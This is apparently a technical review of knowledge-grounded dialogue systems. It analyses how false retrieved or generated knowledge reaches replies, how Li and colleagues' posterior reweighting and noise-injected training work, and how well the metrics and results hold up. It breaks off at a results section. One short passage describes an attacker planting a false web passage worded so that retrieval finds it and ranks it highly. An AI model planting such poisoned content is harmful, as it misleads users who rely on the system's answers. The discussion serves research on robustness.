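# Training dialogue systems to cope with unreliable knowledge: posterior reweighting and noise-injected training

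## How does false knowledge get into a dialogue system's replies?

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a computer system writes each reply using the conversation so far and some relevant outside text. The outside text usually comes from a search over Wikipedia or the web, though a second language model can also write it. Researchers adopted this approach because language models often make things up when they answer from memory alone, but the outside text may also be false.

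A false statement in the knowledge supplied to a dialogue system can easily reappear in its reply as fact. *Reason first, then respond* (Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example. Its system, K2R, writes a knowledge sentence and then a reply based on it. In one test chat, a person remarked that huskies must be working dogs in the north, and K2R produced a sentence about sled racing and replied accordingly. The researchers then replaced that sentence with one saying that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in arctic regions. The reply became "Yes, they are used as delivery dogs by companies such as Starbucks." Adolphs and colleagues presented this as an advantage, since an operator can steer the reply by editing one sentence.

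*Eliciting Knowledge from Large Pre-Trained Models for Unsupervised Knowledge-Grounded Conversation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposes two techniques for coping with unreliable knowledge. Posterior reweighting changes how much each passage influences the reply. Noise-injected training disturbs the knowledge, or its ranking, while the model is learning.

### One turn of the conversation

At each turn, a search engine uses the dialogue history h to fetch a pool of knowledge candidates. Each candidate z is a passage or sentence that the next reply might use. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the best-known test set, the search uses the last two turns and the original topic, and returns about 61 candidate sentences.

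The knowledge selector then scores the pool. Li and colleagues built on PLATO-KAG, a system that Huang and colleagues published in 2021, whose selector turns the history and each candidate into a list of numbers with the same encoder E, passes each list through a learned projection W, and multiplies the two together:

f(h, z) = (W_h E(h))ᵀ (W_z E(z))

The K candidates with the highest scores stay and the rest drop out. A softmax turns the surviving scores into weights that sum to one:

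P(z | h) = exp f(h, z) / Σ_z′ exp f(h, z′)

Finally the response generator works out how probable a reply r is under each surviving candidate, and averages the results using those weights:

P(r | h) = Σ_z P(z | h) P(r | h, z)

The score f is higher for passages that resemble those suited to similar conversations, and the generator's probabilities reflect how people phrased their replies in the training data. Neither formula includes a measure of truth, so a false sentence on the right subject can score as well as a true one.

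Some systems add generated knowledge, a sentence g that another language model writes from the dialogue history. K2R passes this sentence directly to the generator. Li and colleagues thought that was too risky and used g only to adjust the weights of the retrieved candidates.

### Why the generator copies what it receives

Each training example for the reply-writing half of K2R contains a dialogue history, the sentence that a human speaker consulted, and the reply that person wrote. Training raises the probability of the human reply, word by word. Because the person wrote with the sentence in view, its words strongly predict the words of the reply, and the model learns to rely on them. No example contains a wrong sentence that the person ignored, so training never penalizes copying, and the model doesn't learn when to avoid it.

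Perplexity is high when a model assigns a low probability to the real human reply. Adolphs and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.1 when their model received the knowledge sentence the human had used, and 17.9 when it received K2R's own predictions, some of which were wrong. The same underlying model with no knowledge scored 14.7, so by this measure unreliable knowledge was worse than none. They attributed this to overconfidence, caused by always training on correct knowledge.

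Their test on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with short answers, gives a better idea of the scale. A separate question-answering model supplied an answer, and K2R worked it into a conversational reply. The supplied answer appeared in 76% of replies and the correct answer in only 39%, so at least 37% of replies included the supplied answer but not the reference answer. Some of those replies may be correct but worded differently, since the reference lists are short, but most probably repeated a wrong answer.

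The generator can also use injected knowledge that doesn't fit the setting. In a fantasy game, the authors gave a medieval-sounding farmer the single word "Facebook" as knowledge, and he said he hoped to sell his crops there. These injections are hand-picked illustrations, and nobody counted how often they fail.

### Four ways for the supplied text to be bad

An irrelevant passage can do harm even when it is true. Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*, gave versions of the language model GPT-2 either a sentence chosen by a human or one that an automatic retriever had found among 21 million Wikipedia passages. With the largest version and one common way of sampling words, the share of replies that added unsupported information rose from 3.2% with human-chosen sentences to 27.0% with retrieved ones. The retriever often returned irrelevant sentences, and the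 model apparently added information of its own instead. The exact figures deserve little weight, because annotators agreed only slightly with one another and rated about 52 replies per set-up, but the share rose for every model size and sampling method tested.

A passage can also be on topic but false. Some false passages were once true and have gone out of date. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) includes a reply that calls Thierry Henry the current manager of the football club Monaco. He had left the job by then, but he held it when the researchers collected their copy of Wikipedia. Other passages were never true. From here on, this report calls both kinds counterfactual passages.

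When a language model writes the knowledge, an error may be a hallucination, a fluent statement that the model has made up. Li and colleagues had three annotators check 200 sentences from a fine-tuned dialogue model against evidence from search engines, and the annotators found evidence against roughly one in ten. That figure is a minimum, because sentences with no evidence either way were counted separately, and some of those contradicted common sense. More than half of the confirmed sentences needed several sources to confirm them. Li and colleagues welcomed this as a sign that the model can summarise scattered facts, but it also means that checking a generated sentence against a single page may not settle whether it is true.

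An attacker can plant a false passage, for instance by editing a public page that the search covers. Unlike an ordinary mistake, this passage can be tailored to the system. The attacker can borrow the wording of likely questions, so that the search finds the passage and the selector ranks it highly, and then state the falsehood plainly. The husky sentence amounts to this attack without the search step.

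A model can also give a false reply when the supplied passage is correct. *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this failure. In its example, the passage correctly names Argentina as the 2022 World Cup winner, but the model answers France from older knowledge. Fixing this failure means making the model rely more on its source, which is the wrong fix for the husky case.

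### Why a faithful reply can be false

A reply is faithful if it agrees with the supplied knowledge, and factual if it agrees with the world. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines both through entailment. A set of statements entails another statement if that statement must be true whenever the whole set is true. A reply y is faithful to the supplied knowledge K if some non-empty part of K entails y, and factual if some non-empty part of world knowledge, K_w, entails y.

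They then state as a theorem that faithful replies are necessarily factual. Under these definitions, the theorem holds if K lies inside K_w, because any part of K that entails the reply is then also part of world knowledge. Without that condition, the theorem fails. For example, if K contains only the sentence about Starbucks, the reply about delivery dogs is faithful because it follows from that sentence, even though the reply is false.

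Much of the field takes for granted that the supplied knowledge is correct, which makes the assumption easy to miss. Xue and colleagues state it openly. *FaithDial* (2022), a benchmark for faithful dialogue, requires its bot to be truthful, which it explains as giving information attributable to the source. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) refers to "trusted documents" and guards against bad ones by taking care over where its evidence comes from. Santhanam and colleagues do distinguish "consistent" from "correct" replies, but leave correctness for later work.

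The distinction matters because faithfulness and correctness need not rise at the same rate. When Adolphs and colleagues added a filter that preferred draft replies containing the supplied answer, the share of replies that contained it rose from 76% to 96.8%, while the share containing the correct answer rose from 39% to 46.3%. Most of the gain in faithfulness came from repeating answers that did not match the reference. Conversely, a system that ignored the husky sentence and said something true from memory would lose marks for faithfulness.

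### The two main test sets

For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paid pairs of online workers to chat. One played a curious apprentice. The other, the wizard, saw Wikipedia text at each turn, selected the sentence most relevant to the intended reply, and then wrote the reply. The wizard selected no sentence 6.2% of the time. The dataset contains 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics. The test data is split almost equally into a "seen" set, with new dialogues on topics from the training data, and an "unseen" set, with dialogues on 58 topics that the training data lacks.

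*Towards Exploiting Background Knowledge for Building Conversation Systems* (Moghe, Arora and colleagues, 2018) presents Holl-E, a dataset of 9,071 chats about 921 films. One worker wrote both sides of each chat because it was too hard to get two workers online at the same time. The second speaker had to copy or adapt text about the film. Of those replies, 41.2% came from reviews, 34.6% from viewers' comments, and the rest from plot summaries and fact tables. *Generative Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogues* (2023) describes a version of the test set that accepts several human-chosen passages and replies for each turn instead of one.

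Wizard of Wikipedia and Holl-E are awkward datasets for studying misinformation because their labels record which text a person used, not whether it is true. A "wrong" candidate in Wizard of Wikipedia is one that the wizard did not click, and there is usually nothing wrong with the sentence itself. In Holl-E, about three quarters of the relevant replies are based on reviews and comments. Much of that text is opinion, and it makes little sense to ask whether an opinion such as "the film was engrossing" is false.

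### What the measures count

Unigram F1 compares the words of the system's reply with those of the human reply. Precision is the fraction of the system's words that also occur in the human reply, recall is the fraction of the human's words that the system reproduced, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the human wrote "Sled dogs haul supplies across Arctic regions", which has seven words, and the system wrote "Sled dogs deliver hot coffee across Arctic regions", which has eight. They share five words, so precision is 5/8, recall is 5/7 and F1 is 0.67. The true reply "Huskies pull heavy loads across frozen land" shares only one word with the human's and has an F1 of 0.14. F1 can therefore rank a false reply far above a true one if the false reply shares more words with the human's. Shuster and colleagues point out that common words also inflate the score.

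Knowledge F1 is the same calculation, but it compares the reply with the knowledge sentence that the human used. Shuster and colleagues introduced it under that name to check whether a model draws on relevant knowledge. On Wizard of Wikipedia, human replies score only 35.9 out of 100 because people paraphrase and chat, while a model that received the right sentence scored 61.2. A high score means that the reply borrows heavily from the knowledge sentence, but the metric doesn't measure whether that sentence is true. Adding a false clause to a borrowed one also lowers precision only slightly.

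Selection accuracy measures only the selector. Top-1 accuracy is the share of turns in which the selector's first choice is the passage the human chose, and top-K accuracy is the share in which that passage is among the K it keeps. Li and colleagues argue that top-K matters more for a system like theirs, whose generator can draw on any of the K. Scores are low. The best selector of Dinan and colleagues reached 25.5% top-1 accuracy on seen topics. Many of the misses must be harmless, since many true sentences would suit a typical turn. Top-K accuracy has a more serious problem where misinformation is concerned, because a turn counts as a success even if every other passage the selector kept is false.

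Perplexity looks at the human reply of N words (strictly, tokens, which may be pieces of words) and asks how probable the model found each one:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(rᵢ | everything before rᵢ) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave each token a probability of one in ten, on a geometric average. Lower is better, though scores cannot be compared between models with different vocabularies. Since the calculation uses only text a person wrote, it does not directly measure what the system itself would say.

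The remaining method is to ask people. Shuster and colleagues had researchers from their own laboratory check 100 replies per model for output that was factually incorrect or an "admixture of ideas". The rate of such replies fell from 68.2% without retrieval to 7.9% for their best system. Li and colleagues had three annotators score each reply 0 if its facts were right and 1 if it contained hallucinated ones, and took the majority vote. These ratings come closest to measuring factuality of all the measures here, but they don't record whether an error came from the passage or the model's own memory, and with 100 replies a single verdict moves the result by a percentage point. Studies also define hallucination differently. Santhanam and colleagues count a reply as hallucinated if it adds information beyond the conversation and the supplied knowledge, even if the addition is true. Under their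 scheme, the reply about Starbucks would count as factually consistent and free of hallucination.

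## How does posterior reweighting choose between candidates?

A reply usually shows which passage its writer was using. Suppose someone says, "I just got a husky puppy." The search returns sentences about sled racing, about finding homes for retired racing dogs, and about a children's novel in which a husky puppy joins a wolf pack. Any of these could lead to a good reply, so the conversation gives little reason to prefer one. If the reply then mentions a novel about a puppy and some wolves, only one candidate fits. *Bridging the Gap between Prior and Posterior Knowledge Selection* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to distinguish prior selection, in which a system chooses knowledge using only the dialogue history, from posterior selection, in which it also has the reply.

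Posterior selection, which means choosing knowledge when the reply is already known, is much easier, but a working system has to choose before it has written a reply. In posterior reweighting, the system therefore writes a trial reply for each candidate and treats it as the real one. It also compares each candidate with a generated sentence g. The method developed from earlier systems that used the real reply, but only during training.

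### How much a reply reveals

Kim, Ahn and Kim (2020), in *Sequential Latent Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, used Wizard of Wikipedia to measure how much seeing the reply helps identify the knowledge behind it. They asked people to pick out the sentence that the wizard had used in 20 random dialogues. The annotators found it 17.1% of the time from the conversation alone, and 83.7% of the time when they could also see the reply. Adding the reply raised the accuracy of a selector built on BERT, a standard text encoder, from 23.4% to 78.2%. Random guessing scored 2.7%.

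The high scores with the reply show only that a reply identifies the sentence a person used. It would identify a false sentence just as clearly if the person had used one.

### Learning from replies that people wrote

Lian, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Select Knowledge for Response Generation in Dialog Systems*, built a model with two selectors. One computes a prior distribution over the candidates and the other a posterior distribution:

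P(z | h) = exp(z · h) / Σ_z′ exp(z′ · h)

P(z | h, r) = exp(z · m(h, r)) / Σ_z′ exp(z′ · m(h, r))

Here z, h and r are the lists of numbers that encode the candidate, the history and the reply. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and m is a small network that merges h and r into one list.

In one example, a speaker says that she has no favourite band but loves reading *Twilight*. The other speaker's profile contains three facts: she loves the Red Hot Chili Peppers, she has size six feet, and she wants to be a journalist but sells washers at Sears. The facts about the band and journalism both suit the conversation, but the real reply was about loving to write, so the posterior should favour the one about journalism.

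During training, the model draws a candidate from the posterior and learns to produce the human reply from it. Training also pulls the prior towards the posterior, by reducing a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ_z P(z | h, r) log [ P(z | h, r) / P(z | h) ]

This is zero when the two distributions agree, and grows when the posterior assigns high probability to a candidate that the prior assigns low probability. Once deployed, the system has no reply to look at, so it selects using the prior alone.

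In early tests by Kim and colleagues, this method found the wizard's sentence in only 4.8% of turns on seen topics. Adding human labels that record which sentence each wizard used raised this to 23.4%. *PLATO-KAG* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2021) later rebuilt the method on a large pretrained dialogue model and reached 22.4% without any labels, so much of the early weakness probably came from the small networks that Lian and colleagues had trained from scratch.

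Kim and colleagues extended the idea to whole conversations. Replies from earlier turns are known even when the system is in use, so their model uses posterior selection to work out which knowledge those turns drew on, and prior selection only for the current turn. The model found the wizard's sentence 26.8% of the time on seen topics and 18.3% on unseen ones, compared with 25.5% and 14.4% for the strongest model they tested it against.

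### What happens when the reply is missing

Chen and colleagues pointed out a gap between how these models are trained and how they are used. The prior selector has to imitate a posterior selector that has access to the reply. The generator is also trained on passages chosen using the reply, but in use it has to work with whatever the prior selector supplies. Chen and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias.

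An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much damage the mismatch can do. In the model of Kim and colleagues, the KL term pulls the posterior and the prior towards each other, so the posterior selector was right only 32.8% of the time on seen topics, even with access to the reply. When Chen and colleagues stopped the KL term from moving the posterior, the posterior selector's accuracy rose to 52.0%, while the prior selector's rose only from 26.8% to 28.0%. Perplexity worsened from 52.0 to 73.3, because the generator had been trained on the choices of a much more accurate selector than the one it would have to rely on.

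They then added a second training stage, in which the generator trained on passages from the prior selector. Perplexity fell to 45.9, but selection accuracy was still only 27.4%. The large gap between that and 52.0% suggests that a selector that never sees the reply cannot learn most of what the reply reveals.

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict part of the missing information, using a small module that predicts which words the reply will contain. The selector then uses these words to search the pool. For a remark about listening to the Rolling Stones as a child, the predictions included "rock", "band" and "formed", which helped to find a sentence about the band's formation, but also "american", which is wrong. With this module, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 27.9%. Posterior reweighting works similarly, but uses a whole generated sentence instead of separate words.

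Huang and colleagues argue that posterior selection in training also makes a generator copy more, because it always receives passages picked to match the reply. They measured how much each system's replies overlapped with the passage it had selected. The overlap was 0.443 for the method of Lian and colleagues, 0.347 for PLATO-KAG, and 0.334 for human replies. A generator trained with posterior selection would presumably copy a false passage just as readily as a true one.

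A later variant does without a separate network for the posterior. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse and Faithful Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Sequential Posterior Inference*, use the response generator itself to compute how probable the human reply is under each candidate. If all candidates start out equally likely, the posterior is

P(z | h, r) = P(r | h, z) / Σ_z′ P(r | h, z′)

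Running the generator on every candidate would be slow, so a classifier first cuts the pool to five. A second version replaces the equal starting weights with a learned prior. In both versions, the component that makes the first choice learns from the posterior selections and from human labels, and it selects on its own once the system is in use.

Xu and colleagues reported accuracy of 36.2% on seen topics and 34.6% on unseen ones for the version with equal starting weights. Both figures are far above the earlier ones, but the language model was also different. Posterior selection doesn't seem to explain the rise, because a version that learned only from human labels did slightly better, at 37.0% and 34.7%. Posterior selection did bring replies closer to the supplied text, raising the score on FeQA, an automatic test of faithfulness, from 40.4 to 49.2 on seen topics.

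### The selector that Li and colleagues started from

All of these systems stop using a posterior for the current turn once they are deployed. Li and colleagues compute one during deployment and add it to PLATO-KAG, whose selector gives each of the top K candidates a weight P(z | h) based on its score f(h, z).

Huang and colleagues trained PLATO-KAG without labels, using K = 8. For each human reply r, training raises the average probability Σ_z P(z | h) P(r | h, z). Differentiating the logarithm of that average gives the direction in which training moves each score:

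change in f(h, z) ∝ P(z | h, r) − P(z | h)

In this expression, P(z | h, r) is the candidate's share of the average. A candidate's score rises if it makes the human reply more probable than the other candidates do, and falls if it makes the reply less probable. Huang and colleagues' system therefore uses the posterior to train the selector. They describe the system as avoiding posterior selection, which is true in the sense that it doesn't give the generator passages chosen using the reply.

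The formula also explains why the selector did poorly in validation tests after training with K = 1. Its first choice was the human's sentence only 6.4% of the time on seen topics, compared with 25.0% for K = 2 and 25.7% for K = 8. When only one candidate remains, its prior and posterior both equal one, so the difference is zero and the selector gets no training signal.

The generator's probability, P(r | h, z), is the product of the probabilities of all the words in the reply. Replies in Wizard of Wikipedia average about 18 words, so this product can easily outweigh the selector's single weight. Huang and colleagues therefore raise the product to the power 1/T, where T is the length of the reply. This brings it back to the scale of one word's probability, and validation perplexity on seen topics fell from 10.97 to 9.86.

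Huang and colleagues also compared two ways of averaging over candidates. In the first, each candidate has to account for the whole reply. In the second, each word can draw on a different candidate, and this version tended to jumble facts. Given a sentence about the novelist Nicholas Sparks, who wrote *The Notebook* in his spare time while selling pharmaceuticals, it produced a reply about "selling his spare time to a pharmacist". They kept the first version.

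At inference, Huang and colleagues' PLATO-KAG passes only the top candidate to the generator, so a change in the weights matters only if it changes which candidate ranks first. Li and colleagues describe a model that receives all K candidates, which makes the exact weights more important.

### The generated sentence as an answer key

Li and colleagues add a second way to judge the candidates. They fine-tuned the dialogue model DialoGPT-large to reproduce the sentences that wizards had chosen. Given a conversation, the model generates a sentence g as a prediction of what a person would have looked up. They call g "noisy ground truth", meaning that it serves as the correct answer but is sometimes wrong.

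The system measures how close each candidate is to g with the same encoder E and projections W that it uses for the dialogue history:

f(g, z) = (W_h E(g))ᵀ (W_z E(z))

P(z | g) = exp( f(g, z)/α ) / Σ_z′ exp( f(g, z′)/α )

The projection W_h was trained on conversations, but here it is applied to a statement of fact. It was not trained to detect whether two statements agree.

The number α controls how sharply the weights respond to similarity. Li and colleagues set it to 5. If one candidate scores five points higher than another, dividing by 5 reduces the gap to one point, and the closer candidate gets e¹ ≈ 2.7 times the weight. With α = 1, it would get e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight, and g would determine the choice almost entirely.

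There are good reasons to hold g back. Its unigram F1 word overlap with the wizard's sentence was 0.32 on seen topics and 0.17 on unseen ones, so g is weakest where the system has least experience. It can also be plausible but wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker wonders about the history of bowling, and the generated sentence begins, "Bowling is an Olympic sport". The annotators could not confirm this but labeled it as matching common sense, although bowling has never been a medal sport at the Olympics.

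Multiplying the two sets of weights gives a refined distribution:

P\*(z | h) = P(z | h) P(z | g)

A candidate now needs to suit the conversation and also resemble g. The products don't sum to one, but the next step normalizes them. The two factors are not independent, because DialoGPT generated g from the same history h. A false assumption in the conversation can therefore influence both.

The sums in these equations run only over the K candidates that PLATO-KAG has already kept, so the generated sentence g can't restore a true passage that the selector discarded or add a new one. The generator never receives g, but a mistake in g can still affect the reply by giving more weight to a retrieved passage that contains the same mistake.

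### Bayes' rule with an imagined reply

Bayes' rule updates a set of weights in the light of new evidence. The evidence here is the reply:

P(z | h, r) = P(r | h, z) P\*(z | h) / Σ_z′ P(r | h, z′) P\*(z′ | h)

A candidate gains weight if it makes the reply more probable than the other candidates do. Dividing the new weights by their sum makes them add up to one. This sum is easy to compute because only a handful of candidates are left.

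The difficulty is that r doesn't exist yet. For each candidate, the generator therefore writes a trial reply r̄ by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token. A long reply would be at a disadvantage if the system multiplied all its token probabilities together, since every extra token makes the product smaller. Li and colleagues take the mean instead:

P(r | h, z) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ P(r̄ᵢ | h, z, everything before r̄ᵢ)

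where N is the number of tokens in the trial reply. With eight candidates, this means writing eight trial replies at every turn.

Using the mean greatly weakens the influence of the reply. If one 18-token reply has a probability of 0.6 for every token and another has 0.5, their full products differ by a factor of about 27, but their means differ by a factor of only 1.2. A single doubtful word also lowers the mean less than it lowers the geometric mean, which is what PLATO-KAG's power of 1/T produces. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. In a factual reply, the doubtful word will often be a name or a date, where a mistake does the most harm.

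The trial replies also change what the formula measures. Bayes' rule is supposed to compare how well each candidate explains the same reply. Here the generator writes a separate reply from each candidate, so the formula compares how confident the generator is in each reply. A passage therefore scores well if it is easy for the generator to turn into a reply.

Li and colleagues justify the Bayes step by citing Kim and colleagues, whose annotators improved from 17.1% to 83.7% when they saw the reply. The people who wrote those replies had already chosen a sentence, so their replies carried information about that choice. A trial reply carries no such information, because everything in it comes from the history, the candidate and the generator. The step could still help by filtering out passages that fit the conversation awkwardly, but the annotators' improvement does not indicate how much it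 would help.

According to Li and colleagues, posterior reweighting works only if the generator assigns low probabilities when a candidate is unsuitable. To encourage this, they add random noise to the ranking of candidates during training. The reweighting itself involves no training and happens only when the system is in use.

### The final adjustment

The last step raises each weight to a power β and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

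P\*(z | h, r) ∝ P(z | h, r)^β

Raising the weights to a power β below one flattens them. If one candidate has four times the weight of another, β = 0.4 reduces that ratio to 4^0.4 ≈ 1.7. As β approaches zero, all candidates approach equal weight. The order of the candidates never changes, so β would have no effect if the generator received only the top one.

Li and colleagues chose α = 5 and β = 0.4 by trying combinations on the validation data. They searched α between 1 and 10 and β between 0 and 1, so every setting they considered either left the weights unchanged or softened them. Because the validation data has no labels for truth, the search couldn't select for settings that demote false passages.

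All the steps collapse into a single expression. Writing c(z) for the mean token probability of the trial reply,

final weight of z ∝ exp{ β [ f(h, z) + f(g, z)/α + ln c(z) ] }

With the published settings, the exponent is 0.4 f(h, z) + 0.08 f(g, z) + 0.4 ln c(z). Similarity to the conversation therefore has five times the weight of similarity to g. Doubling the generator's confidence in a candidate multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by 2^0.4 ≈ 1.3. None of the three terms measures whether a candidate is factually correct.

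### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and only α and β come from Li and colleagues. Someone asks what jobs huskies do, and three candidates survive:

- **True:** Huskies pull sleds in races.
- **False:** Companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in arctic regions.
- **Irrelevant:** The University of Washington calls its sports teams the Huskies.

Suppose the three candidates score 2.0, 1.8 and 0 against the dialogue history. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 6.050 and 1, which add up to 14.439. Dividing each by the total gives prior weights of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. The true and false sentences get similar weights because both answer the question.

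Now suppose DialoGPT writes a correct sentence about sled dogs, and the similarity scores are 10, 5 and 0. Dividing by α = 5 gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so P(z | g) is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The generator then writes a trial reply for each candidate, with mean token probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Step | True | False | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
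| Prior weight, P(z given h) | 0.512 | 0.419 | 0.069 |
| Similarity weight, P(z given g) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Product of the two | 0.3404 | 0.1025 | 0.0062 |
| Multiplied by reply probability | 0.2043 | 0.0513 | 0.0019 |
| Divided by the total, 0.2574 | 0.794 | 0.199 | 0.007 |
| Raised to the power 0.4 | 0.912 | 0.524 | 0.139 |
| Divided by the total, 1.5756 | **0.58** | **0.33** | **0.09** |

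Before the last two steps, the true candidate has about four times the weight of the false one, but flattening cuts this to 1.7 times. Overall, the false candidate's weight falls only from 0.42 to 0.33. The irrelevant candidate's weight rises slightly, from 0.07 to 0.09, because g and the generator's confidence both lowered it but flattening raised it by more.

The generated sentence contributed most to separating true from false. In the exponent, before multiplying by β, the true candidate leads by 0.2 for its fit to the conversation, 1.0 for its similarity to g, and 0.18 for the trial reply.

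If DialoGPT instead generates a sentence that repeats the claim about Starbucks, the similarity scores become 5, 10 and 0, and everything else stays the same.

| Step | True | False | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight, P(z given h) | 0.512 | 0.419 | 0.069 |
| Similarity weight, P(z given g) | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Product of the two | 0.1252 | 0.2787 | 0.0062 |
| Multiplied by reply probability | 0.0751 | 0.1394 | 0.0019 |
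| Divided by the total, 0.2164 | 0.347 | 0.644 | 0.009 |
| Raised to the power 0.4 | 0.655 | 0.839 | 0.150 |
| Divided by the total, 1.6432 | **0.40** | **0.51** | **0.09** |

The false sentence now comes first, although the conversation and the trial replies both slightly favoured the true one. The true candidate's other advantages add up to 0.38, and multiplying by α shows that the false sentence needed a lead of only about 1.9 points in g, not five, to come first. Flattening limits the damage here, since the false sentence would have held 0.64 of the weight without it, but it also cut the true sentence's weight from 0.79 to 0.58 in the first case.

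## Did posterior reweighting reduce false statements in tests?

A false generated sentence g can push a false passage to the top of the ranking, so how well posterior reweighting works depends partly on how often g is wrong. Li and colleagues measured g's error rate before they tested any replies.

### How often the generated knowledge was wrong

Li and colleagues tried two families of models as knowledge writers: DialoGPT, trained on online conversations, and T5, trained on web documents. They fine-tuned each model on the sentences that wizards chose, then used unigram F1 to compare its output with the wizard's choice in new conversations. As a control, they trained a copy of T5-large from random weights, so its only source of knowledge was the Wizard of Wikipedia training data.

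| Knowledge writer | Parameters | F1, seen topics | F1, unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large from random weights | 737 million | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| T5-large | 737 million | 0.262 | 0.194 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 0.268 | 0.205 |
| DialoGPT-large | 774 million | 0.322 | 0.171 |

On seen topics, T5-large scored only slightly higher than the same model without pretraining, so its score there mostly reflects the Wizard of Wikipedia training data. On unseen topics, pretraining nearly doubled the score. Model size helped surprisingly little. T5-small, with 60 million parameters, scored 0.180 on unseen topics, and T5-XL did only a little better with 50 times as many. Li and colleagues chose DialoGPT-large because it had the best average score, although T5-XL did better on unseen topics, where a dialogue system needs more help.

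Word overlap doesn't measure truth, so three annotators also used search engines to check 100 of DialoGPT-large's sentences from each test set. Each sentence got the label most of them chose. Every sentence made a claim that could in principle be checked, and about 90% were related to the conversation. The annotators found evidence against about 10%. If the count was exactly 10 in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%. They needed several sources for more than half of the sentences they confirmed. The annotators agreed fairly well on these labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.698, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

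Some of the published examples have doubtful labels. The annotators marked as refuted a sentence saying that the dog was the first species to be domesticated, although this is the standard view among archaeologists. KnowledGPT, a rival dialogue system that draws on retrieved text, used almost the same words in a sample reply, so the sentence probably came from Wikipedia. The annotators could neither confirm nor refute a sentence that gives Adam Horovitz of the Beastie Boys the nickname "The Dope Man", but it looks false, since his stage name is Ad-Rock. Labels may be wrong in either direction, so the real error rate could be somewhat above or below 10%.

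Li and colleagues repeated the check with T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. Most results were similar, but T5-XXL wrote more sentences that were hard to verify. Li and colleagues suggested that larger models might be more likely to hallucinate.

### Results for the replies

Li and colleagues wrote their own version of PLATO-KAG because Huang and colleagues had not released their code when this work began. They call the system with both of their techniques PLATO-KAG+. Their released code builds both systems on DialoGPT-medium and uses DialoGPT-large to produce the generated sentence. The two models were trained on the same kind of conversations and may share errors, in which case the generator would be confident about the same false passages that g favours.

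In the table below, the left-hand figure in each pair is for their version of PLATO-KAG, and the right-hand figure is for PLATO-KAG+.

| Measure | Wizard of Wikipedia, seen | Wizard of Wikipedia, unseen | Holl-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram F1 | 0.207 → 0.211 | 0.196 → 0.203 | 0.310 → 0.320 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 26.6% → 25.4% | 23.3% → 23.1% | 25.0% → 27.2% |
| Top-K accuracy | 68.1% → 69.0% | 64.5% → 65.6% | Not reported |
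| Perplexity (lower is better) | 11.51 → 12.37 | 12.75 → 13.77 | 5.82 → 5.50 |

Posterior reweighting improved results most consistently on Holl-E, with gains on all three reported measures. However, nobody rated whether the Holl-E replies were true, and much of the text they draw on is opinion.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, unigram F1 rose slightly, but top-1 accuracy fell and perplexity rose by about 8%. Li and colleagues don't discuss the rise in perplexity, and they play down the loss in top-1 accuracy, pointing instead to the gains in top-K accuracy. But reweighting can't restore a passage that the selector has discarded, so the top-K gains must have come from noise-injected training.

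Li and colleagues call the F1 gains on Holl-E significant but report no significance test. They also give only one score per system and do not indicate how much it would vary if they retrained the system.

### Which technique produced the gains

Li and colleagues ran an ablation, which adds or removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. They began with PLATO-KAG, added noise-injected training, and then added posterior reweighting. The baseline's unigram F1 on seen topics is 0.208 in the ablation and 0.207 in their main results.

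| System | Unigram F1, seen | Knowledge F1, seen | Unigram F1, unseen | Knowledge F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO-KAG | 0.208 | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.183 |
| With noise-injected training | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| With posterior reweighting as well | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.193 |

Reweighting raised Knowledge F1 by 0.008 on seen topics and 0.005 on unseen topics. It added nothing to unigram F1 on unseen topics, where noise-injected training produced the whole increase.

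The improvement from reweighting is small when counted in shared words, although Li and colleagues say that it "greatly improves Knowledge F1". If a reply has 18 words and the wizard's sentence has 22, F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by 40. A rise of 0.008 then means 0.16 more shared words per reply, or about one extra word in every six replies. On unseen topics, it would be one extra word in every ten replies.

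Part of this gain may also come from human labels. PLATO-KAG trains without them, but DialoGPT-large learned from the sentences the wizards chose. Moving weight towards passages that resemble DialoGPT-large's output therefore gives the system indirect access to labels that the baseline never had. This would raise Knowledge F1 even if the method were no better at avoiding false passages.

### Counting the false replies

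With posterior reweighting, the annotators' average hallucination rating fell from 0.0388 to 0.0291 on seen topics and from 0.0962 to 0.0385 on unseen ones. These ratings are the most direct evidence on whether the method reduced false statements.

Li and colleagues say they rated 100 examples from each test set, but 100 yes-or-no ratings can't average 0.0388. The published averages fit 103 replies on seen topics and 104 on unseen ones. The counts below are therefore calculated from the averages, as are the 95% confidence intervals, which use Wilson's method for small counts.

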